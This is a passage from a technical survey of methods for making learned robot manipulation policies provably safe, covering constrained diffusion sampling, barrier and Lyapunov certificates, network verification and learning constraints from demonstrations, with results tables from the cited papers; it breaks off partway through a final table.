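The policies that Huang and colleagues tested collided when the filter was off, even after training on detours. Another approach is to build the constraint into the policy so that the policy itself proposes safe actions. Constrained sampling can guarantee that a plan is safe, and a certified dynamical system can guarantee that a velocity field is safe. Cloning a certified controller gives the broadest guarantee, because its theorem covers the closed loop of robot and network, but it also requires the strongest assumptions.

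### Rejection, projection and guidance

Constrained sampling changes how a diffusion or flow-matching policy turns noise into an action chunk, so that the finished chunk satisfies a constraint absent from the demonstrations, such as avoiding a new glass on the table. Most versions leave the network unchanged.

The simplest technique is rejection, which draws complete chunks until one satisfies the constraint. An accepted chunk is one the policy could have produced anyway, so it usually still serves the task. But safe chunks may be rare. If 20% of samples are safe, 16 independent draws all fail about 2.8% of the time (0.8¹⁶), and the chance of this happening at least once in a rollout of 20 chunks is more than 40%. If only 1% of samples are safe, 16 draws all fail 85% of the time. The robot therefore needs a fallback, such as a failsafe manoeuvre.

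Projection draws one chunk and moves it to the nearest permitted one. This is fast, but the nearest permitted chunk may be useless. Suppose half the demonstrators carried the bottle 10 cm to the left of a glass and half 10 cm to the right, and a box now blocks the left-hand gap. If the sampled chunk goes left, its last few positions lie up to 4 cm inside the box. Pulling them back by 4 cm is a much smaller change than moving the path 20 cm to the right, so projection leaves the bottle in front of the box. The constraint holds, but the bottle is stuck, and no demonstration shows how to continue from there.

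Guidance acts earlier, nudging the unfinished chunk at each stage of noise removal in the direction that lowers a collision cost. The cost is meaningful only for a finished chunk, so guidance computes it on the policy's current prediction of one. Early on, this prediction is an average over all the chunks the noise could still become. As with averaged demonstrations, the average of a left-hand and a right-hand route goes through the glass, and the slope of the cost there may not point towards either route.

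Averaging is even less reliable for joint angles. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) shows two configurations of a seven-joint arm that put the hand within 0.02 mm of the same point, but averaging them puts it 31 cm away. Guidance also needs a smooth cost function that rises near an obstacle, so it discourages contact but doesn't rule it out.

### Projecting and sampling again

CS-Pi combines rejection with projection. It draws a chunk, projects it, mixes noise back into the result, and runs the policy again from there. It repeats this until the policy produces a chunk that needs no correction.

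The amount of noise depends on the distance δ that the projection moved the chunk. The new starting point gives weight n = k/(k + δ) to the projected chunk and 1 − n to noise, where k is a constant. With k = 10, a distance of 2.5 gives 20% noise and a distance of 10 gives 50%. A large correction therefore gives the policy a chance to switch to the route on the right of the glass. A very large k turns the method into projection, and a k near zero turns it into rejection.

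Bhattacharya and colleagues tested this on a simulated Franka arm that moves a small cube from a shelf to a table, with obstacles that were absent from the training data. Each method attempted 150 tasks.

| Method | Collisions | Reached the cube | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 80.0% | 75.3% | 3.3% |
| Guidance | 0.7% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Rejection, up to 100 draws | 38.7% | 68.0% | 34.7% |
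| Projection | 6.0% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| CS-Pi | 3.3% | 84.7% | 81.3% |

With guidance, the robot almost never collided, but guidance also usually kept the gripper away from the cube. Rejection often ran out of draws and needed about 32 times as many network evaluations as CS-Pi.

On a real Franka arm, the policy π0.5 had to put an apple on a plate, with obstacle positions estimated from a depth camera. The safe success rate was 10% for the policy alone, 25% with guidance, 40% with projection and 55% with CS-Pi. Each method had only 20 rollouts, so the difference between CS-Pi (11 safe successes) and projection (8) could easily be chance.

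There is no proof that the loop ever finds a permitted chunk. If the loop finds none within a set number of rounds, CS-Pi projects the last draw and executes the result. This guarantees a permitted chunk if one exists and the projection is exact. On the real arm the projection was not exact, and the median projected chunk still overlapped an obstacle by 9.7 mm. CS-Pi used projection for only 4.8% of chunks, but at least once in 15 of the 20 rollouts. Bhattacharya and colleagues state that this step does not certify safety on hardware.

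### Constraining only the finished plan

Some earlier methods project the sample at every stage of noise removal. Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, argue that this is needlessly strict, because the robot never executes an unfinished sample. Their method imposes the constraint only on the finished one. Each stage has four steps:

1. Remove some noise as usual.
2. Predict the finished plan from the current sample.
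3. Find a plan close to that prediction that satisfies the constraint and has a low cost, such as a short distance left to the target.
4. Mix noise back in to return to the current noise level.

The last stage adds no noise, so its output is exactly the plan from step 3, which satisfies the constraint. The proof therefore assumes only that a permitted plan exists and that the optimiser finds one. A numerical optimiser can fail even when a permitted plan exists, because the space around several obstacles is not convex.

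HardFlow's early predictions are also averages, so they can pass through the glass, as they do in guidance. Li and colleagues suggest leaving the early stages uncorrected because the predictions improve as the noise decreases.

They tested HardFlow on a simulated arm whose hand had to weave around six pillars and some new obstacles, with 50 rollouts per method:

| Method | Rollouts without a collision | Time per plan |
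|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 6% | 0.06 s |
| Guidance | 18% | 0.99 s |
| Projection at every stage | 46% | 0.35 s |
| Projection at late stages only | 76% | 0.24 s |
| HardFlow | 100% | 0.19 s |

HardFlow also reached the target in the fewest steps. Fifty rollouts without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of almost 6%.

The method that projects at every stage also projects at the last one, so its plans should satisfy the constraint too, yet the arm collided in 54% of rollouts. Either the solver often failed or the arm did not move as planned, and the published figures don't show which.

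### A checker that answers yes or no

Projection and HardFlow need a mathematical description of the permitted set. For an arm among obstacles, engineers often have only a collision checker, which takes a set of joint angles and returns yes or no. *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds a sampler around such a checker.

Every position in the chunk starts as a permitted set of joint angles near the arm's current ones. At each stage, the network proposes a change. The sampler checks points along that change and, if it finds a violation, stops at the last permitted point before it. Each stage therefore starts and ends with permitted joint angles, so the finished chunk contains only permitted ones, regardless of which network proposes the changes.

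The same safeguard runs during training, so the network learns with the corrections it will encounter later. Training requires a gradient that describes how the corrected change varies with the network's proposal, but a yes-or-no check doesn't provide one. The method therefore checks pairs of points on opposite sides of the boundary to estimate the boundary's orientation, then uses that estimate to compute an approximate gradient.

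Ma and colleagues tested this in simulation, where an arm had to move a bottle past another bottle. The checker had exact geometry from the simulator.

| Version of π0.5 | Task success | Safe time steps | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 13 of 30 | 78% | 0.07 s |
| Safeguard, no boundary slope in training | 8 of 30 | 100% | 1.81 s |
| Full method | 11 of 30 | 100% | 1.35 s |

The differences in task success are small enough to be due to chance. The delay is a bigger concern, because a person moving at 1.6 m/s covers more than 2 m in 1.35 seconds.

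The method also assumes that the demonstrated actions are permitted. If a demonstrator brushed a glass, the training target lies outside the permitted set, and the safeguarded network can't reach it. The guarantee still holds, but training moves the chunk towards the glass until the safeguard stops it. The safeguard can shorten a proposed change but can't redirect it, so it won't steer around an obstacle by itself.

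### From a safe plan to a safe motion

All these guarantees apply to computed values, not to the robot's physical motion. A HardFlow plan contains both actions and the states they should lead to, linked by a model of the robot that Li and colleagues fitted to the training data. The proof covers only the planned states, and the robot may not reach them when it executes the actions. If the model is wrong by 2 mm per step and the errors add up, the hand is 3.2 cm from its planned position after 16 steps.

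The constraint may also fail between planned positions, which are 2.5 cm apart when the robot moves at 0.5 m/s and takes 20 actions per second. CS-Pi also estimated the obstacles once per rollout, so its permitted set would be out of date as soon as someone moved a glass.

A chunk that is safe throughout can still lead to a collision if it ends with the arm moving too fast to stop. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that CS-Pi cannot recover when a safe chunk has no safe continuation.

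A reachability filter covers most of these gaps, so it makes sense to combine constrained sampling with one. The sampler then supplies plans that the filter is more likely to accept, and the filter provides the certificate.

### A velocity field that leads to the goal

A dynamical system assigns a velocity f(x) to each position x of the robot's hand. It therefore defines the motion from every position in advance, while a sampled plan covers only the next second or so. The hand follows this velocity field through space, unlike the field in flow matching, which acts on noisy action chunks.

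Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, learn such a field from demonstrations together with two functions that certify it. A Lyapunov function V shows that the hand reaches its goal. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and it must satisfy

∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 everywhere except at the goal

The left side is the rate at which V changes as the hand moves. V is like height in a bowl. The hand always moves downhill, so it ends up at the bottom, provided it stays in the region where the condition holds. For example, if the goal is at the origin, f(x) = −x and V(x) = ‖x‖², then V falls at a rate of 2‖x‖².

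A barrier function B shows that the hand avoids the obstacles. Its sign is the reverse of the barrier h in earlier sections:

- B ≤ 0 at every starting position.
- B > 0 at every unsafe position.
- ∇B(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 wherever B is within some small ε of zero.

To get from a starting position to an unsafe one, the hand would have to cross the band where B is close to zero while B is increasing, which the last condition rules out.

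#### Learning and checking the functions

The method uses three neural networks, for f, V and B. It first trains f alone to match the demonstrated velocities, then trains all three together, penalizing sampled positions that violate a condition. After each round it draws a larger random set of positions, adds those that violate a condition to the training set, and trains again. When it finds no more violations, it draws a new random sample for a final statistical check.

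Binny and colleagues set this check to show, with at least 99% confidence, that at least 99% of the workspace satisfies all the conditions. In the simplest version of such a check, 459 random positions that all pass are enough. But the barrier proof needs its last condition to hold at every point in the band. In a workspace of one square metre, the 1% that might fail could be a strip 1 cm wide across the workspace, right next to the glass. Binny and colleagues write that safe motion is formally guaranteed from anywhere in the learned safe region, which is more than the check supports.

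A free-standing glass can also leave the hand stuck, though still safe. Suppose the field takes the hand past the left of the glass from some starting positions and past the right from others. A small change in the starting position changes the path only slightly, so somewhere between them there must be a starting position from which the hand passes on neither side and never reaches the goal. The field must therefore send the hand past the same side from every starting position or violate the Lyapunov condition somewhere, and a random sample could easily miss the violation.

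#### Drawing with a real arm

Binny and colleagues tested the method on eight shapes from a standard handwriting dataset, with five demonstrations per shape and an obstacle near or across the path. For two shapes, the demonstrations ran through the obstacle. The learned field kept the overall shape and bent around the obstacle. An earlier method that uses polynomials instead of neural networks found no solution for those two shapes. When it does find a solution, however, its guarantee of reaching the goal is absolute and covers every starting position.

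A real Franka arm then drew the shapes with a pen. The field controlled the pen's movement across the page, and a separate controller handled its height and orientation. The arm also followed a three-dimensional curve. The paper shows the recorded paths but gives no failure rates, so the test demonstrates that a real arm can follow such a field but does not establish how reliably.

The method tolerates unsafe demonstrations, which is useful for the bottle task. It can do this because the engineer specifies the obstacles separately, so a demonstrator who brushes a glass does not change what counts as unsafe. But the certificate covers only the position of the hand, so the forearm could still knock a glass over. The field also has no camera input, so if someone moves a glass, the engineer has to train and check everything again.

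### Cloning a controller that is already certified

The demonstrator can be a controller instead of a person. In *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022) clone a barrier-based controller that already keeps the robot safe. They clone it because the expert controller needs the robot's exact state, while the clone can work from camera images. Their theorem gives conditions under which the clone is nearly as safe as the expert.

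As before, h is non-negative on the safe set and the robot moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Let G = ∇h·g, which measures how strongly the command u affects dh/dt. The expert has to satisfy a stricter version of the barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −a·h + φ‖G‖² + m₁ + m₂‖u‖

The three extra terms are safety margins, with positive constants φ, m₁ and m₂. The theorem then has three premises about the clone:

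- **Sampling density:** every point on the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, is within a distance r₁ of a training example.
- **Learning error:** on the training examples, the clone's command differs from the expert's by at most M.
- **Smoothness:** within a distance r₂ of the edge, two states a distance d apart produce commands that differ by at most K·d. This covers the camera and the network together.

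#### The proof

Take any state x within r₂ of the edge. Some point on the edge is at most r₂ away, and some training example is at most r₁ from that point, so x is within r₁ + r₂ of an example. By smoothness, the clone's command at x differs from its command at the example by at most K(r₁ + r₂). That command differs from the expert's by at most M. The total difference between the clone's command at x and the expert's at the example is therefore at most

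e = K(r₁ + r₂) + M

The state x is also slightly different from the example, which changes the other terms in the barrier condition. If these terms vary smoothly, large enough margins m₁ and m₂ cover the change. This leaves

dh/dt ≥ −a·h + φ‖G‖² − e‖G‖

Completing the square shows that the last two terms add up to at least −e²/(4φ) for any value of ‖G‖. The clone's errors therefore act like a disturbance that reduces h by at most e²/(4φ) per second. A robot that starts in the safe set then keeps h ≥ −e²/(4φa), provided φ is large enough for this enlarged set to stay within r₂ of the original edge. Cosner and colleagues state a bound twice as large, which is also valid.

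For example, let h be the distance from a gripper to its safety margin, so ‖G‖ = 1 when the robot takes velocity commands. Suppose r₁ is 4 mm, r₂ is 16 mm, K is 2 per second and M is 1 cm/s. Then e is 5 cm/s. With φ = 2 cm/s and a = 2 per second, the gripper may end up 1.6 cm inside the margin. Halving e reduces this depth to 0.4 cm, because the bound depends on the square of e.

Compounding error does not invalidate the proof. The cloned policy may drift far from the expert's path, but it can leave the safe set only by crossing the boundary, and the training data include examples all along it.

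#### The premises in practice

Cosner and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated pendulum and a simulated car, both controlled from images by a network with 3.4 million parameters. Every test run stayed inside the safe set. However, the constants they chose for the car are probably much smaller than the theorem requires, because the true smoothness constants are hard to estimate and would make the expert very cautious. For the pendulum, they based the margins on r₁ alone, but the theorem requires r₁ + r₂. The simulations suggest that the approach works better than the theorem guarantees, but they don't demonstrate the certificate.

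Sampling the edge is feasible for these systems because their states have only two and three dimensions. An arm with seven joint angles and seven joint velocities has a 14-dimensional state, so its edge has 13 dimensions. Ten samples along each would require 10¹³ examples, without accounting for changes in object positions or lighting.

The theorem does not cover human demonstrators, regardless of sampling, because nobody has shown that a person satisfies the stricter barrier condition. With the numbers above, the condition requires a gripper at the edge of the safe set to move away from the glass at 2 cm/s or more. A demonstrator who lets the bottle drift into the glass at 5 cm/s violates it, and so would a perfect clone. Careful demonstrators stay away from the edge, but then there are no examples within r₁ of it. People also give different commands in the same state, so there may be no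 single expert policy to approximate.

An engineer could instead pass the person's commands through a robust barrier filter and record the filtered commands as training data. The expert in the theorem is such a filter, modifying the commands of an arbitrary controller. The recordings would still have to cover the whole edge of the safe set, so someone would have to steer the bottle towards every part of every glass and rely on the filter to stop it.

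### Imitation with adaptive control underneath

Even a perfect clone can go wrong if the robot doesn't behave like its model, for example because the bottle is heavier than expected. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia et al., 2025) proposes an architecture called DRIP that handles policy errors and model errors in separate layers.

The upper layer is a cloned policy trained to match both the expert's actions and their derivatives, which measure how the actions change with the state. The policy learns from the derivatives how to react when the robot is slightly off the demonstrated path.

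The lower layer is an adaptive controller. Like the observer-based barrier filter, it estimates an unknown disturbance from the difference between predicted and measured states. It then smooths this estimate and subtracts the result from the command.

Gahlawat and colleagues measure the result by the total imitation gap, which is the expected distance between the real robot and the expert's path, at the moment when it is largest. By the triangle inequality, this is at most the sum of two gaps:

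total gap ≤ (clone to expert, both in the model) + (real robot to clone in the model)

The upper layer limits the gap between the clone and the expert, and the lower layer limits the gap between the real robot and the model. The upper layer's bound assumes that the expert's control is contracting, meaning that two copies of the system started in different states converge at a rate of at least λ. If the clone's command never differs from the expert's by more than s, and a unit of command changes the velocity by at most Δ, then the best choice of the bound's free constant gives a gap of at most Δs/λ. With Δ = 1, s = 1 cm/s and λ = 2 per second, the clone stays within 5 mm of the expert.

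This guarantee is much weaker than a hard constraint because it limits an average. Suppose the total gap is 5 mm and the expert's path stays 5 cm from every glass. The probability that the robot is 5 cm or more off the path at a given moment is then at most 10%, and the probability that this happens at some point in the rollout may be higher. The guarantee also limits only the robot's distance from the expert's path, so if the expert brushes a glass, DRIP helps the robot do the same.

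The guarantee also requires known limits on the model's errors and on the disturbances, as well as the derivatives of the expert's policy, which recordings of a person do not contain. A follow-up paper, *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026), adds a safety term to the training objective. It also trains the policy on the worst distribution of states within a set distance of the expert's path, and uses the derivatives to estimate what the expert would do there. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated drone that must avoid unsafe regions. The robot model is linear apart from its unknown errors, and the safety term affects the policy only during training.

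### Verifying the network directly

The most direct approach is to prove that a particular trained network keeps a particular robot safe. A verifier starts with a set of possible states, works out every command the network could give for them, and uses a model of the robot to find every state that could follow, called the reachable set. It repeats this for each time step. If none of the reachable sets touches an obstacle, every motion from the starting set is safe for that many steps.

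Exact verification quickly becomes infeasible. It is NP-complete even for a single pass through a network with common ReLU units, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Faster verifiers replace each operation with simple upper and lower bounds and compute a box that contains the true reachable set. The box is larger than that set, and the excess can accumulate from step to step. If each step makes the box 10% wider than necessary, it will be almost seven times as wide as necessary after 20 steps.

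*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) addresses this by running the verifier during training. The training loss penalises boxes that overlap obstacles, miss the goal or are large. In one comparison, policies trained with high and low penalties on box size behaved almost identically, but the high penalty produced much tighter boxes. The loss is only a soft penalty, so the proof comes from checking the boxes after training.

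They also obtained a guarantee with no time limit for a simulated vehicle. The box at step 23 lay entirely inside the box at step 22, so every state in the step 22 box leads to a state in the same box. Once the vehicle enters that box, it never leaves.

They tested how well the method scales on a quadrotor model with a six-dimensional state, two obstacles and 20 time steps. The network had hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 neurons, or about 2,600 parameters. The image network that Cosner and colleagues used in 2022 is more than a thousand times larger, and vision-language-action policies are far larger still. Manganaris and colleagues argue in their 2026 survey that the complexity that makes learned policies capable also seems to limit how confident anyone can be in them.

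Manipulation policies are also harder to verify because they receive images, whereas the quadrotor's network received the state directly. The verifier would need the set of all images the camera could produce for a set of states, and nobody has a formula for how a wine glass looks from every angle in every light. Letting each pixel of one photograph vary within a fixed range defines a set easily, but that set contains many images that no camera would produce and leaves out ordinary changes such as a moved lamp. The verifier also needs a model of what happens after each action, including contact between the bottle and whatever it touches.

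Diffusion and flow-matching policies are even harder to verify, because they start from random noise and run the network several times for each action chunk. A proof has to cover every value of the noise. If some values send the bottle to the left of a glass and others send it to the right, a single box that contains both routes also contains the glass, so the verifier can't prove that the policy is safe even if the bottle never touches the glass. The verifier could divide the noise into small regions and check each one, but an action chunk of 16 steps for seven joints has 112 noise variables, and even splitting each variable's range in half would give 2¹¹² regions.

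## Learning the constraint from demonstrations

Every certificate so far has relied on an engineer to write down the constraint, for example as a distance to a glass or a limit on tilt. This is hard for some harms. Someone carrying an open bottle slows down before a turn and doesn't swing it over a guest's plate, but might struggle to express these habits as inequalities. Researchers have therefore tried to infer constraints from demonstrations. Good demonstrations contain only permitted behaviour, however, so the evidence about forbidden behaviour has to come from what the demonstrators avoided.

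### The shortcut nobody took

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, use an argument now known as inverse constraint learning. It has three premises:

- The demonstration satisfies the unknown constraint.
- The demonstrator wants to minimise a known cost, such as path length, and comes close to the minimum.
- The learner knows everything else that limits the motion, including how the robot moves and where the task starts and ends.

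It follows that any much cheaper motion within the known limits must violate the unknown constraint. Otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it.

Suppose the bottle is 40 cm from its goal in a straight line, and the demonstrator moves it along a 55 cm path. If the demonstrator always takes the shortest permitted path, some point on the straight line must be unsafe. Real demonstrators are less efficient. If their paths may be up to 1 + δ times as long as the shortest permitted path, only paths shorter than 55/(1 + δ) cm are certain to be unsafe. With δ = 0.1 the cutoff is 50 cm, so the straight line still counts as unsafe. With δ = 0.5 the cutoff is about 37 cm, which is shorter than any possible path, so the detour doesn't establish that any path is unsafe.

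The engineer has to choose δ, and a wrong choice creates false constraints. If a distracted demonstrator took the 55 cm path across an empty table, a learner with δ = 0.1 would forbid part of the straight line. The robot would then avoid an empty patch of table, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

A careless shortcut is worse because it erases a true constraint. If the demonstrator goes straight and brushes a glass on the way, the learner marks every position on that path as safe, including the point of contact, and the robot may then touch the glass.

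Chou and colleagues tested the method on demonstrations from people driving a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated a path as certainly unsafe if its cost was less than 90% of the demonstrated path's cost, and lowered the probability that it was unsafe from 1 to 0 as its cost rose from 90% to 100%. The learned map had a larger error than in any of their other experiments.

### What a detour leaves open

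Knowing that a path is forbidden tells us that at least one point on it is forbidden, but not which one. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and look for every way of labelling them safe or unsafe that puts no unsafe cell on a demonstrated path and at least one on each path that scores better on the task objective. In a 5 × 5 grid with four demonstrations, 256 labellings fitted the demonstrated paths alone. Adding the better-scoring paths cut this to three. More demonstrations could not have distinguished between those three, because no better-scoring path passed through only one of the two uncertain cells.

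If the robot moves at most Δx per step, the method provably cannot identify unsafe states more than Δx from the edge of the forbidden region. Any path to the middle first crosses the outer layer of thickness Δx, and that layer alone is enough to explain why the path is unsafe. For a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s with 20 steps per second, the layer is 2.5 cm thick.

A more basic problem is that this result identifies states that are certainly unsafe, while a safety filter needs states that are certainly safe. In the grid version, labelling another unvisited cell as unsafe never contradicts the data, so only the cells the demonstrators passed through are certain to be safe.

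To certify more, the engineer has to assume something about the shape of the forbidden region, as *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) does. For example, if the region is a single disc 8 cm across and one point is known to lie inside it, every point more than 8 cm from that point is safe. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) marks a state as guaranteed safe only if it is safe under every constraint that fits the demonstrations. These guarantees depend on the assumed shape, so a second glass on the table could invalidate them.

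Assuming a known cost is another weakness, since people rarely minimise path length alone. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) allows the cost to be partly unknown and requires only that no small change to a demonstration would improve it. But a demonstrator who takes a wide path around a glass may be avoiding it or may just prefer smooth curves. In *DEMONSTRATE*, Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025) call estimating the cost and constraint together difficult and often ambiguous. They first learn the cost from demonstrations without obstacles, then learn the constraint from demonstrations around an obstacle.

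Rickenbach and colleagues tested this on a simulated Franka arm with four tabletop tasks and 50 runs per task. Collisions ended 5.5% of the runs, compared with 10% for an earlier system in which a language model writes the constraints as formulas. The demonstrations came from a controller, so they were probably closer to optimal than human ones would be. They also ran the method on a real arm, but the paper gives no collision counts for those runs.

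### The point of no return

A safe demonstrator avoids both collisions and states from which the arm can't brake in time to prevent one. Safe demonstrations therefore don't show which states are collisions and which only make a collision inevitable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that an ideal learner recovers the whole set of states from which failure is inevitable, which control theorists call the backward reachable tube.

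The proof compares the demonstrator with a policy that ignores the constraint and visits every state with some probability. Let ρ₀(x) be how often this policy visits state x, and ρ_E(x) how often the demonstrator does. The best classifier for telling their states apart is

c(x) = log(ρ₀(x)/ρ_E(x))

The function c is infinite at every state the demonstrator never visits. A safe demonstrator never enters the tube, so c is infinite throughout it. If the demonstrator also visits every state outside the tube, c is finite everywhere else, and the learned constraint forbids exactly the tube.

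This helps safety filters, because the states outside the tube form the largest control-invariant set, which is what a barrier function needs. But the result requires the demonstrator to visit all those states. People who keep the bottle at least 10 cm from every glass never show that 8 cm is also safe, so the learner would forbid it. Qadri and colleagues tested a simulated car with about 200 demonstrations and attribute the classifier's errors to the demonstrations covering too few states.

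The tube also depends on how hard the robot can brake. A constraint learned from an arm that brakes gently would keep a harder-braking arm farther from the glass than necessary. Using the harder-braking arm's constraint on the gentler arm is more dangerous if a filter treats everything outside the learned set as safe, because the gentler arm could then reach states from which it cannot stop in time. The same problem can arise on a single arm if people demonstrate with an empty bottle and the robot later carries a full one.

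### Fitting a barrier to safe demonstrations

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn a barrier function h without any assumption about the demonstrator's cost. They assume that they know how the robot moves, and they look for a smooth function that satisfies these inequalities:

- h ≥ γ_safe at demonstrated states.
- h ≤ −γ_unsafe at sampled states just outside the region that the demonstrations cover.
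- At each demonstrated state, the demonstrator's own action satisfies the barrier condition, which limits how fast h may fall.

The recorded action shows that a suitable action exists, so nobody has to search for one.

A function could satisfy all of these conditions at the samples and still fail between them. To rule this out, suppose h changes by at most L per centimetre and every point in the outer layer is within ε cm of a sample. Then h is at most −γ_unsafe + Lε throughout the layer, which is negative if ε < γ_unsafe/L. For example, if γ_unsafe = 1 and L = 0.5, every point must be less than 2 cm from a sample. The same reasoning extends the barrier condition from the demonstrated states to nearby states.

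The inequalities can conflict. A demonstrated state and an unsafe sample may be very close together, and h has to fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe between them. Larger margins allow sparser samples but make h steeper, which requires denser samples. Robey and colleagues verified every condition for a two-dimensional problem, but verifying them for an arm would take far too many samples, as would Cosner and colleagues' method.

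*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the proof to imperfect robot models and to states estimated from camera images, provided the engineer can bound the errors in both. It also assumes that each measurement corresponds to only one state. This assumption fails if the arm blocks the camera's view of a glass, because the same image then fits many positions of the glass.

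The unsafe samples are the weakest part of the method. Robey and colleagues have no unsafe demonstrations, so they draw a small ball around each demonstrated state and label a thin layer around all the balls as unsafe. The label means only that no demonstrator went there. The theorem shows that the robot can remain in the region the demonstrations cover, which implies safety only if every ball is free of unsafe states. If a demonstrator brushed a glass, the fit may still succeed, and the certified region may include the state where contact occurred.

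### Unsafe or merely unfamiliar

A state can be unsafe without being unfamiliar, and the reverse. All four combinations occur in the bottle task:

| | Demonstrators went there | Demonstrators never went there |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Carrying the bottle well clear of the glasses | Carrying it high over an empty part of the table |
| Unsafe | Brushing a glass that only wobbles | Knocking a glass over |

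A filter that keeps the robot in familiar states prevents it from knocking a glass over, but it also blocks the high route and lets the robot brush against the glass. Staying in familiar states helps a cloned policy perform well, but the filter doesn't certify that the robot will avoid harm.

*Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) describes an early filter of this kind for manipulation. The filter uses a function g, fitted to be positive in the region the demonstrators visited. The robot carries out the policy's action only if g is larger than the maximum decrease in g that the action could cause. Otherwise, it makes small trial movements to find a direction in which g increases, and it stops if it gets too close to the edge of the region. As long as this rule keeps g from going negative, the robot stays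 in the estimated region.

The safety proof assumes that this region contains no unsafe state, which the demonstrations alone can't establish. The proof also has a gap because it treats g as the same function from one step to the next, although the method fits a separate g for each time step.

On a real surgical robot following a line on moving gauze, the filter cut collisions from 76% to 12% of runs and raised completed runs from 24% to 52%. A collision meant straying more than 4 mm from the line. The demonstrations never left the line, so unfamiliar states and collisions were almost the same thing. In a simulated pushing task with separate forbidden areas, the filter reduced collisions by 83%, but the robot completed only 65% as many runs as it did without the filter.

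Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, explicitly aim to keep the robot in familiar states. They train a cloned policy that gives a probability for every action, then sample random actions at demonstrated states. When an action is improbable under the policy, they predict the state it would lead to one step later and label that state unsafe. They then train a neural network barrier on these labels. The method works on compressed camera images, and the demonstrations must be safe but can be inefficient.

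Castañeda and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee control invariance. Training only encourages the barrier conditions at a finite set of points, and they have no smoothness argument like the one Robey and colleagues use to extend the conditions to the points in between. Their filter therefore isn't guaranteed to keep the robot in familiar states, let alone safe ones.

It still worked well in simulation. The share of time in violation fell from 46.7% to 0.3% for a robot moving around a room and from 81.0% to 1.6% for a car in a corridor. Even 1.6% is a lot for a hard constraint, since it amounts to 0.8 seconds of contact with a wall in a 50-second drive. The room was also an unusually favourable test, because Castañeda and colleagues collected 5,000 short runs with random actions and kept only those without a violation. The states missing from the data were therefore mostly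 unsafe, whereas demonstrations by skilled people carrying a bottle leave out many more safe states.

### Comparing the demonstrator with a careless controller

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, go back to the shortcut argument to find better unsafe examples. They assume a known model of the robot and a reference controller that pursues the goal without regard for safety. States that this controller visits and the demonstrator avoids are probably unsafe. Training repeats four steps:

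1. Run the reference controller with a filter based on the current barrier.
2. Train a network c to output 1 on states from these runs and −1 on demonstrated states.
3. Run the reference controller without the filter, and label its states unsafe where c is at least some threshold.
4. Train a new barrier on these labels.

They compared the method with one by Lindemann and colleagues, which treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, and with a barrier trained on the true labels. Each table cell gives the collision rate, then the success rate.

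| Simulated task | Lindemann and colleagues | Yang and Sibai | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0%, 10% | 0%, 81% | 0%, 86% |
| Pendulum | 5%, 95% | 0.2%, 99.8% | 0.6%, 99.4% |
| Car | 69%, 6% | 1.8%, 98% | 0.3%, 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75%, 0% | 17%, 77% | 1.5%, 98% |

The quadrotor result comes from a faster version of the training. The full version took about a quarter longer and reduced collisions to 9.3%, which is still six times the rate with true labels. The in-distribution method collided in 66% of quadrotor runs. Yang and Sibai think it performs worse when demonstrated states are densely packed in few dimensions, because a state one step away from a safe one is often safe as well. They expect this to matter less in high-dimensional problems, so these tests may understate how well the method would work on an arm.

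The tests also suit the new method because the demonstrations came from the same reference controller with a safety filter added, so the demonstrator left the reference path only when safety required it. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if a demonstrator deviates for any other reason, the learned constraint grows to include safe states. For the bottle task, the reference controller could be a planner that goes straight to the goal. A cloned policy would be a poor choice because it has learned the demonstrators' detours.

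Performance was very sensitive to the threshold, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four tasks. Yang and Sibai suggest trying several values and keeping the one that does best on validation data. Choosing this way requires someone who can recognise a violation, even if nobody can write down the constraint.

### Learning from observation alone

*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no record of the demonstrator's actions and no reference controller. The robot practises in simulation while a network learns to distinguish its movements from the demonstrator's. The network scores each move from state s to state s′ as h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)), where h is a barrier function and α is an increasing function. A negative score means that h has fallen too fast, and the robot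 earns a higher reward for moves with higher scores.

To train h, Vishwakarma and colleagues assume that all the demonstrator's states are safe and all the robot's are unsafe. Many of the unsafe labels are right early in training, when the robot runs into walls, but more of them are wrong as the robot improves. The researchers acknowledge that the method can suppress behaviour that is safe but rare in the demonstrations.

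The barrier was added to two existing imitation methods, GAIL and the planning-based MPAIL, and tested on a small real car. Each method drove the car 20 times with the barrier and 20 times without it, among obstacles in positions not used in training.

| Method | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
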